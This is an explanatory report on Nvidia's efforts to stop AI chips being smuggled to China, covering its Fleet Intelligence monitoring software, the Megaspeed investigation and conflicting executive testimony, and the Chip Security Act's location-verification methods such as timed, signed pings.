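Site visits are Nvidia's most direct way to check on chips it has sold. In October 2025, an Nvidia team went to check equipment at one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites but could not finish. Teter testified that the team had heard that Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). He said he then ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed.

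Nvidia's staff couldn't inspect machines that a customer was supposed to have in the building, and that was enough for Nvidia to act without proving that any chips had left. Denying a customer future chips is a strong penalty, and Nvidia can impose it without a hidden switch in the hardware or a court order.

A site visit shows only where the chips are that day. One buyer reportedly set up about 2,400 H100s in Malaysia for inspection, then moved them to China some weeks later. A second, unannounced visit would have been much harder to pass.

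Information about a sold chip is useful only if it reaches the people who can act on it. Teter said that sales, finance, legal, shipping and other departments shared responsibility for export control, with no single executive in overall charge. An engineer who notices that a customer's machines are gone may not know that the sales team is about to approve another order. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and said on 30 November that it was considering external candidates.

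### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is a free service that lets the operator of a data centre see the condition of its Nvidia chips on one dashboard. Nvidia's technical documents describe the following steps:

1. The operator logs in to Nvidia's online platform and creates an enrolment token, a code for connecting its machines to the service.
2. It installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent uses less than 100 MB of memory and under 1% of the processor's time, according to Nvidia (2026). Anyone can read its source code.
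3. The operator runs a command to enrol the server. In the same command it gives the server a "compute zone", a label that groups machines by location. The server appears on the dashboard within about five minutes, as Nvidia's *Inventory* explains.
4. The agent reads the temperature, power use, workload and errors of each chip, along with software versions and details of the server. It sends these to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the machine's settings.
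5. On chips that support it, the agent also runs an identity check, which Nvidia calls attestation. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and an Nvidia server compares them with the values it expects. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand.
6. The operator can download an inventory of its machines, including a version that Nvidia has digitally signed. It could give this to a government auditor.

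Nvidia may receive no data even when a customer installs the agent. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes sending data to a remote service as optional, and the agent can write its readings to a local file instead. A rule requiring customers to use Fleet Intelligence would therefore also have to require them to keep the connection on.

The compute zone, a label supplied by the operator, is the simplest information about location. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives data centres, states and countries as examples, and describes operators assigning their machines to zones on the dashboard. Since version 1.4.2 the agent has supplied the label, but the operator still sets it when enrolling the server, and could presumably label a server in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur". If the operator leaves the label out, the dashboard shows "Unassigned".

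Nvidia can also estimate a chip's location without asking the operator. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the software measures how long messages take to travel between a customer's system and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. That can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia wouldn't learn which building the chip was in, but the country matters most for a chip that should be in Malaysia.

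To confirm that particular chips are still in Malaysia, Nvidia needs both the identity check and a location estimate. The identity check alone shows that a genuine Nvidia chip responded, wherever it is. A location estimate alone gives the rough location of the server that responded, which may not contain the chips on the invoice.

The service accepts chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but Nvidia supports the identity check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. Faking a Blackwell chip's signature would be much harder, but someone could in principle alter the agent's public code to send invented readings for H100s that had already left for China.

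Fleet Intelligence also doesn't show who is using a chip. Its readings can show that a server in Malaysia is busy all day, but not whether a cloud company is renting it to a customer in Beijing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has recently introduced rules on remote access that concern Malaysia and Singapore, among other countries. To follow these rules, a cloud company has to know who its customers are, which readings such as chip temperature don't show.

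### What happens when a smuggler leaves it off

If a smuggler or an honest owner chooses not to install the agent, the chip works normally and Nvidia receives no data from it. As long as the software was optional, Nvidia therefore could not tell from missing data whether a chip had been smuggled.

Missing reports are more informative once a customer has enrolled its machines. Suppose a neocloud in Johor enrols 300 servers in January, and 250 of them stop reporting in the same week in March. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a power failure or building work, but Nvidia would have good reason to send someone to look, and could refuse further sales until it got an answer. The best argument for Fleet Intelligence is that it covers the weeks after an inspection, when the H100s reportedly left Malaysia.

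The service already records much of what this would need. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a "last seen" time for each machine and a chart of the percentage of machines online over the past ten days. Operators can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for a certain period. This would not erase the evidence of a diversion, because the service keeps a record of every machine it removes and the machines still appear in inventory reports.

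These records can help only if someone outside the customer's company looks at them. Nvidia designed the dashboard for the operator, and an operator that smuggles its own servers already knows they are gone. In its November announcement, Nvidia described a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". That leaves much of the work to the customer and BIS. A stronger arrangement would have Nvidia's compliance staff review the records and investigate when a group of machines disappears.

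Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off smuggled chips in China, but could probably use the data to work out how they got there. It could then stop supplying the customer that had bought them.

The number of enrolled chips is still small. Teter and Nvidia both put it at more than 100,000, while Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips to China in 2025 alone. Nvidia operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. The early users were also volunteers, and a company that volunteers to let its supplier monitor its chips is unlikely to be planning to smuggle them.

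The November requirement should bring in more of the customers that matter. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. But the requirement as announced covers only neoclouds outside the United States. It doesn't mention distributors or ordinary companies that buy servers for their own use. A smuggler might therefore avoid Fleet Intelligence by setting up a fake engineering firm instead of a fake cloud company.

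### From a maintenance tool to a weapon against smuggling

Huang told the Senate committee in a written statement that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, in its December 2025 announcement, Nvidia had presented the software as a way to keep data centres running, with functions such as finding overheated machines and failing parts. It didn't mention smuggling or export controls. At the time, Nvidia was also inviting customers to try a similar product, Nvidia GPU Health, which it promoted as a way to increase uptime.

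Reuters (2025) reported on 10 December 2025 that Nvidia had built location verification technology that could help fight smuggling. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the software agent would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory", and the site noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that it could locate a chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) later reported that Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but had declined to elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

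Huang may have been honestly describing a purpose that Nvidia had kept quiet. The company had a reason to talk about uptime, because foreign customers would be more willing to install a maintenance tool than a tracking device. The Reuters report supports this explanation, since it shows that people were discussing location verification from the start. Alternatively, Nvidia may have built the software mainly for maintenance and promoted it as an anti-smuggling tool once Congress was asking what the company had done. Monitoring power and temperature is useful to any data centre, so Nvidia would have had a reason to offer the software even without smuggling.

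Nvidia changed the software during 2026. For instance, it added its digital signature to inventory reports, which is more useful for persuading outsiders than for finding hardware faults. The bigger change was making the software compulsory for some customers. Huang's description would have been hard to defend while every customer could decline to install it. His description was more reasonable by the time he testified, but the requirement was only three days old, so it can't have prevented much smuggling by then.

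### The H200 as a test

The H200s that Nvidia sold to China under licence should have been easier to check than chips sold through a chain of resellers. The US government had approved the buyers, and Nvidia knew who they were. The buyers also had a strong reason to accept conditions, since they had no other lawful way to own chips that good.

Teter testified that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200 because he believed the chip could help Nvidia compete with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. That month Trump announced that the United States would allow shipments to approved Chinese customers. In January the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

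At BIS's request, Teter gave the draft conditions to the Chinese buyers and sent their edits back to Washington. The buyers stood to benefit from weaker checks, and Nvidia from a deal they would sign.

Nvidia had reportedly proposed applying some customer-screening rules only to purchases of at least $1 billion. Evans reports that when Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about this, Teter could not recall the final threshold. Teter said that more detailed checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms.

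A billion dollars would be a very high threshold. If it applied to rented computing time at $2 per chip-hour, the price that DeepSeek assumed for V3, a customer could run about 57,000 chips for a year before reaching it. The threshold is almost 180 times the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's training run. A military laboratory that wanted to use H200s through a cloud company could easily stay below it. However, this was only a proposal, and the terms that Chinese buyers agreed to may have been stricter.

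Nvidia apparently did little to check the chips after they arrived. Teter could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections, and said he had initiated none. When asked whether Nvidia had verified all its H200 shipments to China, he answered, "I don't think we have." He also knew of no reviews inside the country.

In Nvidia's defence, there were few chips to inspect. On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Teter said the company later shipped a relatively small number before shipments stopped. Another department might have made checks that he didn't know about. But he had helped negotiate the conditions and could not remember whether they included inspections, which suggests that inspections were not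 a priority.

Software could not easily have filled the gap. Teter told the committees that Fleet Intelligence was not well suited to Hopper chips. The missing identity check is a likely reason. Nvidia's main technical tool against smuggling therefore works poorly on the most powerful AI chip it has been allowed to sell in China. That made physical visits more important, although Chinese authorities might not have welcomed American inspectors.

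Teter also said that he had long seen reports that China's military wanted Nvidia chips, but had seen little evidence of military use at scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because he testified that Nvidia had limited visibility into how its Chinese customers used its products. Nvidia stopped selling to a customer in Malaysia after one inspection that it couldn't complete, but Teter knew of no inspection that it had tried to make in China, where its licences depended on who used the chips.

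## Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew about a suspect customer

Megaspeed is the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian equipment Nvidia's staff could not finish checking in October 2025. It denies any wrongdoing over the suspected diversion, and by early December 2026 prosecutors had charged nobody. Whether it diverted any chips is unresolved. The evidence about what Nvidia did while officials were investigating is much better, because Huang and Teter both testified about it under oath, though they disagree on some important points.

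### A new company with very large orders

Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed. The newspaper traced the business to 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, and put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia products at about $2 billion.

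Later figures are higher. Reuters has reported contracts worth $13.3 billion, though not everything under contract has necessarily been delivered. The most exact figure is for November 2025 alone, when Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Blackwell model. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, values them at about $787 million. Megaspeed kept its machines in data centres run by other companies, and some of its hardware was in warehouses.

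Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Teter testified that "the diligence process did not find any red flags" and that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had caused concern, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

One of BIS's standard red flags is a customer with little or no business background. A company that is only months old usually has no revenue, so it has to buy chips with someone else's money. Many honest cloud companies borrowed to buy their first chips, but Nvidia could still have asked whose money it was. If its staff asked and got a convincing answer, they did what BIS wants exporters to do with a red flag. Teter says they saw no red flag at all, which is a weaker defence.

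Ownership could matter even more. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, unlicensed sales to it after October 2023 broke the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. But a company with Chinese origins doesn't necessarily have a Chinese parent, and neither US department has said publicly that Megaspeed had one.

### What Nvidia had heard by the summer of 2025

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). Huang told senators that he learned of a US investigation that year. Teter testified that Nvidia also knew the department was carrying out post-shipment checks on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to the index to his interview in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript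 of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). These checks test whether exported goods reached the customer and place named in the paperwork. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities asked for records on Megaspeed at about the same time, though Teter did not say which agency asked.

News that officials are checking a customer does not establish the "high probability" in BIS's definition of knowledge, since an inspection may well find nothing. But it is a good reason to ask questions, and BIS can infer knowledge if a company wilfully avoids the answers. Published accounts of the testimony describe no inquiry by Nvidia itself that winter. Teter, whose legal department oversaw export compliance, testified that he first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, about two years after Nvidia took on her company.

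In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. This was a much more specific warning because it named one customer, and the word "indirect" showed that the investigators were also interested in chips Megaspeed had bought from server makers. Nvidia still couldn't conclude from the request that diversion was probable, but from then on it would have had trouble explaining new sales it made without investigating.

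In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The joint statement does not give the results, but it says the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, learned from Raymond Teh, a senior executive at the company, that Singapore was investigating Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Asia. Teh told him that a lawyer for Megaspeed had met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Jay Puri, its longtime head of sales, to discuss the investigation. In late summer Teter called Kessler at BIS to ask about the case, which Huang also knew about by then.

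According to AsiaOne, Teter said no one raised a concern about diversion. He may have meant no one inside Nvidia. The US government was investigating possible export violations, which is itself a concern about diversion.

Nvidia has a good answer to some of this. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. BIS could have required a licence for sales to Megaspeed by sending Nvidia a letter, as the government had done for the A100 in 2022. It could also have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its public list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Megaspeed was still not on that list in November 2026, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). But the government's answer doesn't mean that it had vouched for Megaspeed, since investigators may not want a suspect's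 supplier to do anything that would alert the suspect.

### June or October

These warnings make the date of Nvidia's block important. If Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, it acted within weeks of the records request, and its critics could hardly have expected it to move faster. If it stopped in October, it acted about five months after the request.

The two departments and Huang say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June, and an Nvidia spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company banned all sales and shipments then. But Teter says he personally ordered the block in October. Evans notes that Teter could not recall a block in June. Teter also testified that Nvidia never told the government that it had listed Megaspeed in June. When House investigators asked whether either department had checked the date with Nvidia, he said "Not to my knowledge"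 and suggested that officials may have "read it in the reporting". Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) quotes both executives' testimony, including these answers.

The date is one of several points on which the accounts differ.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When did Nvidia put Megaspeed on the no-sell list? | June 2025 (the two departments, Huang and an Nvidia spokesman) | October 2025 (Teter) |
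| When did Huang learn of the block? | "Quite a bit later" (Huang) | "Right away" (Teter) |
| Did Huang have a say in it? | "Nobody asked me" (Huang) | "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it" (Teter) |
| Why did Nvidia impose it? | Its staff could not complete a check in Malaysia (Teter, to the House) | Bad publicity about Alice Huang (Teter, to a White House official, according to a person familiar with the call) |
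| Who was in charge of export compliance? | Teter had "ultimate control" (Huang) | It was a "team and companywide effort" (Teter) |
| Did deliveries stop? | Nvidia has banned all sales and shipments since June 2025 (spokesman) | Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 chips that November (Malaysian trade records) |

Both dates could be right. Someone in sales or compliance might have stopped new orders in June, after the records request, and Teter might have ordered a formal block in October without knowing about the earlier one. He allowed for this when he said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October." The no-sell list is an internal Nvidia record, so a dated entry should settle the question. The departments' statement is weaker evidence if Teter is right that nobody at Nvidia gave them the date. They issued it while facing criticism over the case, and a June listing made their records request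 look effective.

Two separate blocks would also explain part of the disagreement about when Huang found out. If Nvidia's staff stopped orders in June and Teter told Huang about his own block in October, Huang did learn "quite a bit later" than June. But the rest of their accounts would still conflict. In Teter's account, Huang approved the block, while Huang told the House that nobody had asked him and that he could not recall knowing the reason for it.

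Huang may have forgotten. The conversation was more than a year old when he testified, and he said he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but couldn't recall the details. Teter's account is more specific, and it doesn't obviously help him, because October is a worse date for Nvidia than June. But it spreads responsibility for the decision to Huang, who had told the same committees the previous day that Teter was responsible for compliance. Written messages might show who is right. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang testified that he routinely deletes his, so they may have to come from Teter or the compliance staff.

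Teter's two reasons for the block are easier to reconcile. *The New York Times* published its report on Megaspeed in the same month as the failed check. Nvidia could have sent a team to Malaysia because of the publicity, then imposed the block because the check failed.

Teter says his staff heard about the Malaysian government's inspection from Megaspeed itself. If the inspection was real, Megaspeed was obeying the authorities, and its refusal was not suspicious in itself. Nvidia could have asked the Malaysian government to confirm the inspection. The block on sales is still the strongest point in Nvidia's favor under the BIS definition, because a company that tries to inspect the equipment and stops selling when it can't is not avoiding the facts.

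### Deliveries after the block

In November 2025, Megaspeed imported 17,544 chips, enough to fill more than 240 of Nvidia's largest racks. The chips arrived one month after Teter's block and five months after the June block.

Teter testified that Nvidia doesn't automatically notify server makers when it adds a company to its no-sell list. A server maker could therefore have kept filling Megaspeed's orders without knowing that Nvidia had blocked the company. Nvidia could have prevented this, because it usually knows who the server makers' customers are. Or Nvidia may have sold these chips before the block, since server makers need time to build and deliver a rack.

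The two possibilities have different legal consequences. If the chips left Nvidia in August, the company may have been unable to recall them. But if it shipped chips to a server maker after October knowing they were for Megaspeed, it was supplying a customer it had decided to stop supplying. Teter accepted that Nvidia has a responsibility not to ship to a server maker when it knows the chips are going to a cloud company that is diverting them. BIS sets a lower standard for knowledge than that. Nvidia's shipping dates for those GB300s would show which possibility is correct.

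Nvidia's spokesman said that the Commerce Department has since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. The permission mattered because the export rules forbid selling or servicing an item with knowledge that it was involved in a violation. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, which is harder to explain. A server maker that looked up Megaspeed's status might reasonably have concluded that Nvidia was happy to supply it.

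Huang told the House that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time Nvidia blocked it. By Nvidia's standards, he may be right. Megaspeed's imports of $787 million in one month equaled less than 0.4% of Nvidia's revenue for that fiscal year, and some of that money went to server makers. But those imports were worth more than the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in the Super Micro case.

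### What Nvidia counted

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later, it said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but did not say how many chips it had found. If hardware was still missing in December, Nvidia's November assurance was premature.

Bloomberg found two other problems. Nvidia had told US officials how many chips Megaspeed bought through its hardware partners, but the figure was 50,000 too low. Nvidia had also told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed might have moved its machines out by then, or rented the space under another name. Nvidia declined to comment.

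The missing 50,000 chips matter because inspectors can only look for what is on their list. If a customer has bought 100,000 chips but the supplier's list shows 50,000, inspectors can find every listed chip and truthfully report that nothing is missing, while the other 50,000 could be anywhere. It isn't clear whether Nvidia's inspectors used the same figures that the company gave the government, but if they did, even a perfect result would have left most of the question unanswered.

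A good count would need a complete list of serial numbers and access to every site. Inspectors would also have to open the crates and read the numbers on the machines, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers. They could check a random sample from the full list instead of every chip. If 1% of a customer's chips are gone, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample of 3,000 would give the same chance of detecting a 0.1% loss.

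Checking such a sample would have been an inexpensive precaution for a customer of this size, but Nvidia would have needed a correct list to draw it from and a policy for handling small losses. Teter did not know whether even 50 missing Blackwell chips would have made Nvidia concerned about diversion.

Even a perfect count covers only the day of the visit. Teter acknowledged such limits in his interview, saying that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every processor at Megaspeed and that he could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. His claim was far more careful than the one Nvidia had made to Bloomberg a year earlier.

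### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, four days before Huang's House interview, Bloomberg reported that Blackwell chips had reached a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Its reporters had read loan documents that Chinese companies submitted to regulators. According to Stan, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack with 72 GB300 chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200s.

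Nvidia has reported no licence to sell Blackwell chips in China, and none for the H200 before February 2026. If the documents are accurate, someone almost certainly broke the export rules. The Shuoyao rack is a newer version of the two-ton Grace Blackwell system that Huang had described in Taipei as too big to smuggle.

Loan documents can be wrong, and borrowers have an incentive to exaggerate their collateral. At the value per chip in the Malaysian import records, a 72-chip rack would be worth about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of what Shuoyao borrowed. Shuoyao may have pledged other assets too, or paid a black-market price. But the rack is real, and when the reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database, they found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it.

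None of this shows that the rack came from Megaspeed. Bloomberg could not establish how it reached China, and Shuoyao says that its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Gigabyte declined to name the rack's first buyer, though investigators could get the name with a subpoena. The case for diversion would be very strong if that buyer was Megaspeed or a company buying on its behalf. If it was an unrelated distributor in another country, the rack would be evidence of smuggling, but not by Megaspeed.

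Nvidia's late-2025 counts can't rule out a connection either. The rack's 72 chips equal only about 0.4% of what Megaspeed imported that November, so an incomplete count could easily miss them.

### What Huang said he knew and believed

Huang told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted Nvidia chips. Two days later he told the Senate that he did not believe it had. A critic would have to refute these statements in different ways. The first is about Megaspeed's conduct, limited to what Huang knew, and is misleading if he knew of diversion or left out strong evidence of it that he knew about. The second is about his own belief, so it is false only if he believed something else. Neither statement rules out diversion. When asked whether he knew of any, Teter said, "I don't think I know that even today."

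Huang's answer to the House that he knew of no diversion may have been honest, but it is almost no evidence that there wasn't any, because by his own account he knew very little about Megaspeed. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company, whether it had subsidiaries, or what checks Nvidia had made on it. He did remember thinking that it had "good operations".

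The two statements also leave open whether Nvidia had knowledge in the legal sense. It would have been more useful to ask Huang how likely he thought diversion was after the records request, and again after the failed inspection, and what he did to find out.

BIS's rules don't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, so what Huang himself knew doesn't settle what Nvidia knew. People in Nvidia's sales, legal and inspection teams each knew something about Megaspeed by October 2025. On the public evidence, the case that Nvidia had "knowledge" of diversion is weak for 2023 and 2024. It is stronger, though far from proved, for any chips Nvidia shipped after the October block.

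### Huang's relationship with Alice Huang

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products after separating from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

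Huang did not disclose the relationship. He told the House that "nobody knew about my personal relationship with Alice", so it could not have affected whether his staff told him about the block. The staff could not have been lenient with Megaspeed because of a relationship they did not know about, but this also means that nobody could keep Huang away from decisions about Megaspeed.

No public evidence shows that the relationship helped Megaspeed become a customer. Nvidia took the company on in 2023, and Huang testified that he was in "sporadic" communication with Alice Huang from late that year. The events of summer 2025 are more troubling. After Huang and Puri met Megaspeed's lawyer, Teter understood that senior executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He called Kessler and later relayed his conversations with BIS to Megaspeed's lawyer. The two House chairmen said that Nvidia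 had approached the US government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about the Singapore investigation.

According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Teter contacted the Commerce Department's investigators in August 2025, saying he had Kessler's permission, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and its officials deny that anyone senior told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered with their work.

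A supplier deciding whether to keep selling to a customer under investigation has good reason to ask the regulator about it, but much less reason to tell the customer's lawyer what the regulator said. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, may have passed on nothing sensitive, or may have been trying to get an explanation from Megaspeed. But even a hint about what investigators are interested in could help a company under suspicion. Teter was also acting after a meeting that included a chief executive with an undisclosed personal interest, and that relationship could have influenced him even if he didn't know about it.

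Some US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Jensen Huang has said he doesn't believe it. Reuters has been unable to reach her for comment. The Justice Department had not taken a public position by mid-November 2026. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now. It also says it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

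Customer checks don't normally detect foreign intelligence officers, so if she was one, it would be unfair to blame Nvidia's compliance staff for missing it. But they could have been expected to find out who owned Megaspeed, who paid for its chips and who rented them. Huang could not tell the House what checks Nvidia had made on her or her company.

The best evidence that Jensen Huang did not protect Megaspeed is Teter's testimony about the October block. If Teter is right, Huang had a chance to object to cutting off Alice Huang's former company but agreed to it at once. Huang says nobody asked him, in which case he deserves no credit for the decision.

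## Nvidia's case against mandatory location checks on chips

Nvidia relied on site visits, purchase records and Megaspeed's own statements to find out where Megaspeed's chips were, and it never got a complete answer. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of location check for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Both sponsors are Republicans, but the bill also has Democratic supporters.

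Nvidia objected to such controls in its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that controls built into a chip are backdoors, that hostile people exploit backdoors, and that customers would lose trust in American technology. Nvidia doesn't name the bill in the post, and much of the disagreement is about whether its argument applies to the bill.

### What the act would require

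People in this debate often use five terms interchangeably. The table defines each one and shows how the act would treat it. The quotations are from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the act that Huizenga offered on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. "The Secretary" is the Secretary of Commerce.

| Term | Meaning | Treatment in the June 2026 text |
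|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is | The Secretary must require a method that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Tracking | Keeping a continuing record of where each chip is | The Secretary "may" keep a record that includes "the location and current end-user" |
| Geofencing | Making a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area | The act does not direct the Secretary to require it |
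| Kill switch | A mechanism that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely | The act does not direct the Secretary to require it |
| Backdoor | A hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security | The word does not appear, but the act does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip |

Supporters of the bill sometimes overstate the protection in the last three rows. *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point defence by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June wording is weaker. It begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" and then lists things the Secretary need not require. The act therefore can't be used as an order to install kill switches, but it doesn't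 ban them. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

Still, the text doesn't mandate kill switches. It also doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes gaming cards.

The bill has become looser since its introduction. The original text, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required chips to carry location verification within 180 days of enactment. The June version would give the department 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. The requirement would apply only as far as it was consistent with the department's recommendations. The Secretary could also waive it, after giving Congress 30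 days' notice, for reasons that include an undue burden on American competitiveness.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, criticises the bill as too weak. Rehman quotes the March 2026 committee version, which required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a check failed to rule out diversion. Under the June text, the rule "may" require this, which matters because a failed check is of little use if only the chip's owner hears about it.

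### Inspection, attestation and signals

The act names three ways to verify a chip's location, and then allows any other method that the Secretary finds reliable enough.

Inspection means "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the place where the chips are supposed to be. It needs no new technology and works at air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for the inspectors. An owner could also move the chips after an inspection, as one buyer reportedly did when it moved 2,400 H100s out of Malaysia after Nvidia's visit.

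Attestation here means a company's formal statement that all its chips are accounted for, not the automatic identity check a chip can perform. An American company or its subsidiary could make the statement if it certified that it kept continuous control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. So could any other organisation the Secretary considered reliable. This would suit Microsoft if it ran its own data centre in Malaysia, but it would be a poor way to check a young cloud company like Megaspeed because the department would be relying on the company's own word.

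The third method is "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Software or firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) can do this on existing hardware.

The Secretary of Commerce could require different methods in different regions and from different companies. A large American cloud company in Ireland might only have to sign a statement, while a new company in Johor might have to accept pings and inspections. The Secretary could also decide never to require pings. Someone who thinks pings are dangerous has a reason to oppose that method, but would need another argument to oppose the whole act.

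### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Suppose a company says that a particular Blackwell chip is in Singapore. A server in Singapore can test the claim like this:

1. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
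4. It works out the greatest distance the messages could have covered in the time.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 8 milliseconds after a message was sent to it, the message and reply can have covered at most 1,600 km in total, so the chip is no more than 800 km away.

| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest possible round trip in fibre | Possible with an 8 ms reply? |
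|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | Yes |
| Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | No |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | No |
| Shanghai, China | 3,800 km | 38 ms | No |

The chip's reply to a location check easily rules out Shanghai, but it can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. That often won't matter, because if the rules allow the chip in both countries, the government mainly wants to know that it isn't in China.

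The reply time sets only a maximum distance to the chip. Congestion, indirect cables and a busy machine all add time, so a chip in Johor might take 45 milliseconds to reply. That is long enough for a reply from Shanghai, but it is not evidence that the chip is there. The server can try again and use the fastest reply, because no genuine message can arrive sooner than physics allows. Under the June text, the department's rule may allow reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before anyone has to report a failure, which would keep a slow network from immediately raising suspicion of a crime.

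For the same reason, relaying messages through a computer in Singapore would not help a smuggler in Shanghai. The chip would still have to sign the random number, and the number would have to travel to Shanghai and back. The calculation does, however, depend on some assumptions:

- The secret key stays inside the chip. If someone could copy it, another machine could answer in the chip's place.
- The record of which key belongs to which chip is correct.
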